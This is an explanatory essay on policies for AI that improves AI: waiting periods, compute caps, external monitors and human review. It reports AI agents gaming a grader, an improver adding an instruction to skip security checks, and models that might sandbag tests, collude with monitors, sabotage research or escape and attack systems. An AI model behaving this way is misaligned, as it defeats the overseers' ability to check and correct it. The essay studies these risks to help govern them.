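In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. Developers run many copies of one trained model, each on a separate task with its own automatic grader. Each loop replaces human judgement with some signal, and a signal that works for code may be useless for choosing a research question. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because without new input the system keeps amplifying what it already produces.

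He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the human authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they used feedback poorly and stuck with approaches that had clearly failed. This is good evidence that those agents could not run open-ended research alone. It is weaker evidence about a loop in which people choose the questions and agents do the rest, which is closer to how the leading developers work.

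The definition of "self" in self-improvement also matters when drafting rules. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that a system called ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 60.0% to 85.6% by changing the agent's scaffold and not the underlying model. A rule that defined the "self" as the model's weights would not cover this change.

A developer could also let two models take turns, with model A redesigning the training of model B and then B redesigning the training of A. Both could become more capable each time, though neither would be improving itself. A rule limited to self-improvement wouldn't cover this, so the rule could instead apply to any AI that changes a model the developer will use in later AI research. Regulators would then need to know which models contributed to which, and lineage records would help with that.

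### Tools have always helped to build better tools

The term "recursive self-improvement" would be too broad to regulate if it covered everything that helps produce a better version of itself. A blacksmith can use a hammer to make a better hammer, and a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, can compile its own next version. Huxiu describes human civilisation as a slow form of recursive self-improvement going back tens of thousands of years.

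One reply is that the hammer and the compiler don't decide what to improve. Huxiu's November survey distinguishes AI that improves some other system from AI that improves itself, keeps the change and uses it in the next round. On this view, a model that answers better because it thought for longer hasn't improved itself, since it will be the same model the next day. The hammer doesn't improve itself either, and the compiler probably doesn't, because programmers write its next version. But the boundary isn't sharp, because a model can suggest a change, choose among changes or decide which problem to work on, and people can be involved to any degree at each point.

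Law often has to grade a continuum. Drivers become gradually more impaired as their blood alcohol rises, but most American states set a legal limit of 0.08%. The risk barely differs between a driver at 0.079% and one at 0.081%, but the limit is useful because blood alcohol roughly tracks the risk and police can measure it in the same way for everyone. California's and the EU's computing thresholds for AI models work on the same principle.

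This answers the complaint that any line would be arbitrary, but the proposals have no measure comparable to a blood test. Google DeepMind counts how often people give instructions, while Anthropic estimates how much of the research Claude leads. A developer could improve its score on DeepMind's measure by having staff send one extra message per task. Loops also vary along several dimensions, so autonomy alone doesn't rank them by risk. A search with little freedom can change something important, and an agent with a lot of freedom can work on something trivial. Broad categories could still work at the extremes, since almost everyone would treat a coding assistant differently from agents that retrain their successor. The cases in between would be disputed, and a regulator would need access to each project to settle them one at a time.

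### Human approval in name only

Even if the grades were defined perfectly, a person could still approve a development loop that no person understands. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of governance assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Institutions already cope with limited gaps in understanding. Legislators, for example, supervise central banks without being able to check their economic models, because they can set the goal, question the bankers and consult economists who disagree with them. Such supervision becomes much harder if the only experts who can explain a change are copies of the AI that proposed it.

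An experiment with HyperAgents shows how a sensible reviewer who looks only at test scores could approve a bad change and every later version that inherits it. The researchers Roesner and Kohno gave the system practice tasks involving websites with unverified security certificates, which browsers normally reject because an impostor could be running the site. According to Pu and colleagues, the part of the system that makes improvements responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code even on harmless new tasks, and further rounds of improvement on clean data did not remove it.

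Speed makes this worse. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) recounts another experiment, in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick. The people in charge had a monitor and a reporting channel, but neither helped because they didn't read the complaints until afterwards.

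The British scheme's automatic freeze gives people time, but they still have to understand the change well enough to decide whether to lift the freeze. The written case helps if it covers things a reviewer can check, such as who chose the tests, whether staff have practised restoring the old version, and which results would have stopped the change. It helps less if the reviewer must judge whether a new learning method will produce a safe model. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. If so, a reviewer has no agreed standard for judging whether a case is good enough.

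Regulators could at least measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports project images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens and record how many the staff notice. The external panel could plant flawed cases among the real ones in the same way. A reviewer who approved most of them would be signing without properly checking. Passing wouldn't prove that reviewers could catch faults nobody had thought of yet, but it would be much better evidence than signed forms.

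Making reviewers personally responsible would help too. The Economic Observer essay calls for developers to name the people responsible and to carry liability insurance that matches the loop's level. Someone who may have to answer for a decision has a reason not to approve what they don't understand. But a company could give the job to a junior employee who takes the blame, so the responsibility should fall on someone with the power to stop the project.

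### Delay

Review time depends mostly on how many changes count as routine. Suppose a developer's agents make 10,000 changes a day and 1% of these need a written case. If two people spend two hours each on each of the 100 cases, they need 400 hours, a full day's work for 50 reviewers. If the agents become twice as productive, the developer must hire 50 more reviewers, spend half as long on each case, or move some changes into the routine tier. The last option requires neither more staff nor shorter reviews, and it is the hardest for outsiders to notice. In the British scheme, human researchers set the tiers before each project, and if they work for the developer, they will be under pressure to count more changes as routine. The external panel should therefore be able to change the tiers.

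Some delay is also useful. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. A small fraction of the neutrons in a reactor appear seconds after the atoms split, which slows changes in the chain reaction enough for operators to control it. Pesce argues that delays likewise keep AI development slow enough for institutions to act, and that these delays are disappearing. A compulsory waiting period would deliberately restore some of that time, and a two-day approval would restore a little as a side effect.

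The cost of review could also protect the largest companies from competition. Huxiu's article on the term objects that only the leading developers can afford safety reviews. This objection is reasonable if the full British scheme is applied to every AI laboratory, but weaker against the Chinese scheme, which sets no requirements for ordinary assistance and requires only isolation and logs at level 2. A start-up would face the expensive requirements only if it let AI do most of its research, and by then it would probably also be spending heavily on computing power.

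### Relying on a competitor's model

Ginns and colleagues worry that a monitor from the same provider as the research model could share its blind spots or collude with it, so they would require a second monitor, from a different AI provider, to approve everything that isn't routine. Some independent support comes from small-scale experiments in which hidden traits passed much less readily between models with different origins.

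But the monitor would see a company's most valuable research, and the monitor's provider could be that company's closest competitor. OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Anthropic's servers process the details of its next training run. OpenAI could ask to run Claude on its own isolated machines, but then Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI with Claude's weights. A government facility could hold both the research and the weights, if both companies trusted its security. An open-weight model would avoid these problems, but it might be too weak to check the work of a more capable model.

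The competitor would also have a commercial interest in the result. A monitor that froze too many runs would slow its provider's rival, and nobody could easily tell whether the provider had made it that cautious on purpose. The external panel could compare the monitor's decisions with those of other monitors, but this would take more time and expose the research to another company. Ginns and colleagues admit that their plan assumes developers will accept the arrangement willingly or the law will require it.

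### The missing legal mandate

No law requires any of these schemes, and competition gives developers a reason to avoid the burdensome parts. As of July, no major company had slowed development of its own models because of recursive self-improvement, according to the Economic Observer essay. OpenAI has since paused some training, but it did so in response to escaped agents and dangerous cyber capabilities.

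Existing rules cover only part of what the proposals need. A company could write risk tiers into the framework that California's SB 53 requires and then face penalties for ignoring them, but it could also delete them later. The White House accord is unenforceable. The directors' duty of oversight that Stanford Law School describes could encourage a board to set up real approvals, but it would not give an outside panel the power to block anything.

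*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems right for some of the measures here, even without a new law. A developer could already keep a copy of its logs with an outside body or stop a model from choosing its successor's tests, and an embedded evaluator could check both. These steps would cost little and wouldn't require an agreed definition.

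The external panel is different because its value lies in its power to block a training run. A company that set one up voluntarily could dissolve it, or withdraw its access, the first time it blocked an important run. Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks halfway through a study, even though that check could not have stopped anything. Only a law could give a panel lasting power to keep a run frozen. Level 5 of the Chinese scheme would need more than a national law, because a joint international assessment would require governments to let foreign experts examine their leading companies' most secret work.

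## Speed limits on AI that builds its successor

A person who has to approve each new model may not have time to understand it first, so some proposals would limit the pace of the development loop. In the best known, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in November 2026 that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Forecasters who modelled this wait found that it would add a few months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

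### From red lines to pacing

Researchers proposed restricting AI that improves AI long before any system could do much of that work. The Asilomar AI Principles, drafted at a conference in California in 2017, called for strict safety and control measures on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan from October 2024, would have banned AI that improves other AI, to help prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years.

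In 2025 Joshua Clymer and colleagues pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that it was unclear what meaningful human approval would involve. They proposed four minimum safeguards for developers whose agents do much of the research, but none of these limits how fast the developer can go. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test models, detect agents that misuse computing power, promptly tell their government about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft.

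The pace itself became a mainstream concern in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to a headline collected by The AI Daily Brief. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. The policy writer Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want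 and supporters claim benefits it wouldn't bring.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

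Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

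Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes many of the details. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a model's training, internal use, or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

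Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from routine jobs that companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to the full loop without people. He considers it dangerous for any company to attempt the full loop, and proposes the waiting period as a way to separate it from the routine jobs. A company would have to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

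Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

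Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Even so, the security repairs were probably worth more than the delay.

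### When improvements feed on themselves

Whether the loop needs a speed limit depends partly on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with four quantities:

- The gain is how much more productive research becomes when AI gets slightly better at it.
- The share retained is the part of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model.
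- The rising difficulty is how much harder further progress gets as researchers use up the easier ideas.
- The delay is the time before an improvement returns as faster research.

The first three combine into a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = gain × share retained / rising difficulty

A small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small step in capability makes research 30% more productive, that half of this gain is retained, and that the same step makes further progress 10% harder. R is then 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5. When research is very fast, an unexpected gain of 1 point becomes 1.5 points after one delay and 2.25 after two. If slow human review cut the share retained to a quarter, R would be 0.75, and the same gain would shrink to 0.75 points and then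 0.56.

When R is below 1, a company with plenty of chips and researchers can still improve its models quickly without any self-amplification. A loop whose R has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress for a while. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled therefore doesn't show whether the company's R is above or below 1. To find out, someone would have to measure over several generations whether each improvement was becoming more effective at producing the next.

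Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. In the simulations, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, and superintelligence means much better performance under the same conditions. He set the pace so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050.

| Gain | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
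| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain, and the levels that define AGI and superintelligence are arbitrary. But feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence far more than the time before AGI, so people could get plenty of warning before AGI and very little after it. With a gain of 0.5, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback, even though R never reaches 1.

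Amplification also ends in all these simulations. As the remaining problems get harder, R falls back below 1, unless a breakthrough opens up new problems. Bottlenecks can end amplification sooner by reducing the share retained. By Amdahl's law, AI that did 90% of the research work instantly would make the whole job only ten times as fast.

Good research judgement may be such a bottleneck, because it is hard to check and therefore hard to train. In ronbodkin's model (*AI Takeoff*, 2026), AI is slow to learn to judge whether an experiment's score reflects anything valuable, and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work arrives in February 2029. If AI learns this skill as quickly as other research skills, the date moves to June 2027. This uncertain assumption changes the date by 20 months, several times the effect that forecasters expect from a 60-day wait.

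Companies can also raise each other's R above 1. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's, their combined R is 1.1, even though neither would amplify its improvements alone. A speed limit on a single company could therefore leave the industry accelerating.

A waiting period lengthens the delay, which doesn't appear in the formula for R. It can slow amplification but can't prevent it. However fast the research, a small extra gain needs at least this long to double:

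shortest doubling time = delay × ln 2 / ln R

With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the doubling time is about 10 months. A wait that added 2.5 months to the delay would raise the doubling time to about 14.5 months.

### Five generations in two years

Counting generations makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that the first generation takes 3 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, because better models do the work faster. The times are 3, 2.4, 1.92 months and so on, and they add up to a finite total:

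3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 months

This pattern can't continue forever, because some steps can only get so short. If it did, infinitely many generations would fit within 15 months. If each generation included a one-month training run that nobody could shorten, and only the other two months shrank, developers would complete 7 generations in the first 15 months and 14 in two years.

The next scenario is the version without a bottleneck, plus a wait of 2.5 months (about 75 days) after each model. Work on the next model is assumed to stop during the wait.

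| Generation | Month trained, without waits | Month trained, with waits | Month the wait ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Five models complete their waits within 24 months, and a sixth exists by then but can't yet work on its successor. The wait also causes a proportionally larger delay as the loop speeds up. It would make a one-year generation about a fifth longer, but a two-week generation would take about six times as long. This may make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will improve very quickly, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

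In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model during a wait, since it is only slightly worse. The illustration's weak point is that it assumes work stops. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is about two or three times the wait, however many generations there are.

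Lifland reaches similar results. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, which he calls generous. Both estimates come from the same family of models and have wide uncertainty, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. But the reason the effect is small doesn't depend on the details. A developer that waits loses only the difference between its newest model and the one before.

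### Few large steps or many small ones

A waiting period limits how many steps a developer can take but not how big they are. On a hypothetical capability scale, five generations that each improve on the last by 50% reach about 7.6 times the starting level, while five that each double it reach 32 times. A developer could save up ideas and computing power during the wait and use them in one big step. That might be more dangerous than several small steps because staff would have less experience with anything similar.

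The opposite problem is that a developer could avoid the wait by improving its model in very small steps. If "significantly greater capabilities" meant at least 10% better than the previous model, 18 improvements of 4% each would double the model's capability without triggering a wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule leaves less room for this because it covers any model that advances the frontier, though Anthropic decides which models those are.

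annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait. In the example, the third improvement of 4% would bring the total to 12.5% and trigger the rule. Before using a version of the model internally for anything but safety testing, the developer would have to send its hash to an auditor and wait a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. An auditor could allow one named version to skip the wait in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that was already doing damage.

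Capping the size of each step and setting a minimum time between steps would create a real speed limit. If no model could be more than 10% better than the last one to complete its wait, and each wait lasted 2.5 months, capability could grow by at most about 58% a year, however fast the agents worked. But this requires a measure of capability that developers can't easily manipulate, and no such measure exists yet.

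Small models could also let developers avoid a waiting period. In early December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would combine a waiting period with a limit on research computing from April 2027. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the limit blank for now. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but object that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Algorithms may be improving so fast that a new model below this threshold would be better at research than a larger one from several months earlier. The developer could then switch to the new model instead of waiting.

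### What a rule could limit

Time is only one of the things a regulator could limit. The main alternatives measure different things, and each has its own loopholes.

| Limit | What it measures | How a developer could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period | Time between finishing a model and using it in research | Make many small updates, save up for a big jump, or use exempt small models |
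| Capability step | Difference in test results between a new model and an earlier one | Train the model to do badly on the tests, or improve its tools instead of its weights |
| Research compute | Share of chip time spent on making models more capable | Label the work as safety research, pay another company to do it, or use hidden chips |
| Human approval | Whether a person has agreed to the change | Approve without understanding, or split a big change into routine ones |

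The AI Futures Project would require companies to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This wait is several times as long as Amodei's. Apart from any slowdown, a misaligned model would get its chance to sabotage research, or to shape its successor in its own interest, much later. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for research, so society would see new capabilities with less of a lag behind developers than it does now.

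That advantage also creates a loophole, because other companies could use a released model for AI research while its developer was still waiting. Lifland and colleagues worry that start-ups would do such research and that the results would reach the developer. A rule would have to cover research that others do for the developer, and possibly research that competitors do with the model.

A capability limit comes closest to what people worry about, but it relies on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch a model that deliberately does badly on them by training it on AI research tasks to reveal its real ability, and by checking the company's records for signs that staff had trained it to hide that ability. Neither check would help much if the tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the best models.

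Limits on research computing would probably slow progress more than a short wait would. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example company uses 64% of its computing for this research before the cap. Most of the freed computing would serve customers, bringing in revenue, and the rest would go to safety research and safeguards.

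Regulators would then need to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard because much research is both. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of the safety research they count towards a minimum share. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for all the computing but share the benefits with its competitors. However, publishing everything could make the research less useful, because companies wouldn't want to include their best methods.

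In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether safety research needs to take computing power from capability research. In his economic model, a developer can also take it from customers. Doing this early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The size of the reduction depends on assumptions about how well computing power turns into safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The result suggests that part of the value of a slowdown comes from how developers use the time, and that a company that waited 60 days without doing extra safety research would gain little.

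In Burtsev's terms, a compute limit mostly slows the whole loop without changing R, although it could reduce R if it left agents too little compute for their experiments. Human approval can reduce R more directly, because changes that people reject never reach the next model, but it loses this effect if people approve everything.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a compute limit, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, which has more effect later. This makes sense because the two have different loopholes. Both also depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could evade almost any limit on research by breaking the rule on chips that nobody monitors effectively. A regulator that wants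 to enforce a waiting period therefore needs an account of all the company's computing, not only a list of its models. Dean and Larsen's longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) argues that strong auditing could keep the error in such accounts to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

### Would the leading companies benefit?

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that leading companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. It applies better to the audits and risk assessments, which a large company already has staff to handle, than to the waiting period. The waiting period most sets back the company with the best model and does not affect a start-up without a frontier model.

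Other parts of Amodei's plan don't look much like regulatory capture either. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection through regulation would normally ask for the opposite. Still, regulators shouldn't let Anthropic define what counts as a "significantly" more capable model, because that definition would determine when the rule applied to its own models.

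Critics also suspect that Anthropic talks about slowing down because it is good publicity. It had just sold shares to the public, and a company that warns about its product's power also advertises that power. The 14-day wait gives the critics some support, since Amodei recommends that everyone wait at least four times as long. But a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead to a less careful competitor, so a short voluntary wait is consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest. The motive matters less once a rule is compulsory and someone else enforces it. Until then, outsiders should judge Anthropic by whether it keeps to the 14 days when a competitor is ahead. Embedded evaluators could check this.

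AI companies that agreed to slow down could break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. Most of the experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

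A company that decides by itself to wait 14 days avoids the antitrust problem, because it hasn't agreed anything with a competitor. A waiting period that Congress imposed on every company would also avoid it, because the companies would be obeying a law and not a private agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer legislation over a pact between chief executives, but not a strong objection to the waiting period itself.

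### What a delay would cost

Faster AI progress could save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, even a four-month delay would lead to a great many deaths. But the waiting period would restrict only research on more capable models, so hospitals and drug companies could start using a new model during the wait. They would only have to wait a few months longer for later models.

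wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears a much greater loss. On this view, rapid progress depends on a huge flow of investment, and once investors lose confidence it will be very hard to restart. A pause would then probably mean an "AI winter", and humanity might never build superintelligence. This is a serious argument against a long halt, but a weak one against a short wait during which companies keep selling their newest models. Larsen and Dean's compute limit falls between the two. Companies would earn more from customers in the short run, but investors who had paid for rapid progress might still sell.

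### Rivals abroad and hidden training

The best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind American ones, so a four-month delay in the United States could use up much of its lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the more important American advantage is computing power, since the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, so it could catch up again after a delay. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, such as if export controls on chips stopped working, or if China combined its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

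The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. These replies work for a delay of months but not for the many years that Lifland thinks alignment will require, so he considers an agreement with China necessary for making the risk very small.

Such an agreement would be harder to verify than a missile treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs. A large data centre is also easy to find, because it uses so much power and cooling, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. A waiting period is even harder to check, because a country could break it without starting a training run, by letting its newest model write the code for the next one.

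Inspectors would therefore have to start with the chips. Governments could declare how many they have and where, and inspectors could check this against sales records and electricity use. Inside the data centres, inspectors could check whether the declared model had done the recorded work, using the same hashes and random re-runs that help to trace how a model was built. Each government would have to trust that the inspectors weren't stealing its models. Inspectors would miss small hidden clusters, but a country would need a very large one to keep up with the frontier unless algorithms improved a great deal.

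No such system exists. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It could help the two governments during an emergency, but neither would learn from it what the other was training.

### The case for stopping

Some critics think that no speed limit is enough. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver has to stop because slowing down doesn't remove the danger. He calculates that if six generations separate us from an AI nobody can control, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock, who allow for research on older models, estimate less than half that delay. Häggström thinks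 a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, but mainly to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. He still welcomes Amodei's waiting period and recommends making it longer. Even a 14-day wait lets a company practise keeping its best model out of its own research.

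Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would sacrifice great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The central disagreement is over how long it will take to learn to align much more capable systems. If a year or two is enough, a combination of limits might provide most of that time, although the 60-day wait alone would not. If it takes decades, none of these speed limits would provide nearly enough time.

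Within one country, a pause might be easier to enforce than a speed limit. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their computing to serve customers, so auditors wouldn't have to separate permitted from forbidden research. Companies could still prepare training data beforehand, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. A government would also have to decide when to end the pause, which is difficult given the state of the evidence. For a later stage, the AI Futures Project proposes letting companies continue if outside assessors put the risk of existential catastrophe below a set level, for example about 1% a month for each company. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group admits that even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve, and that companies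 would pressure assessors to declare their AI safe.
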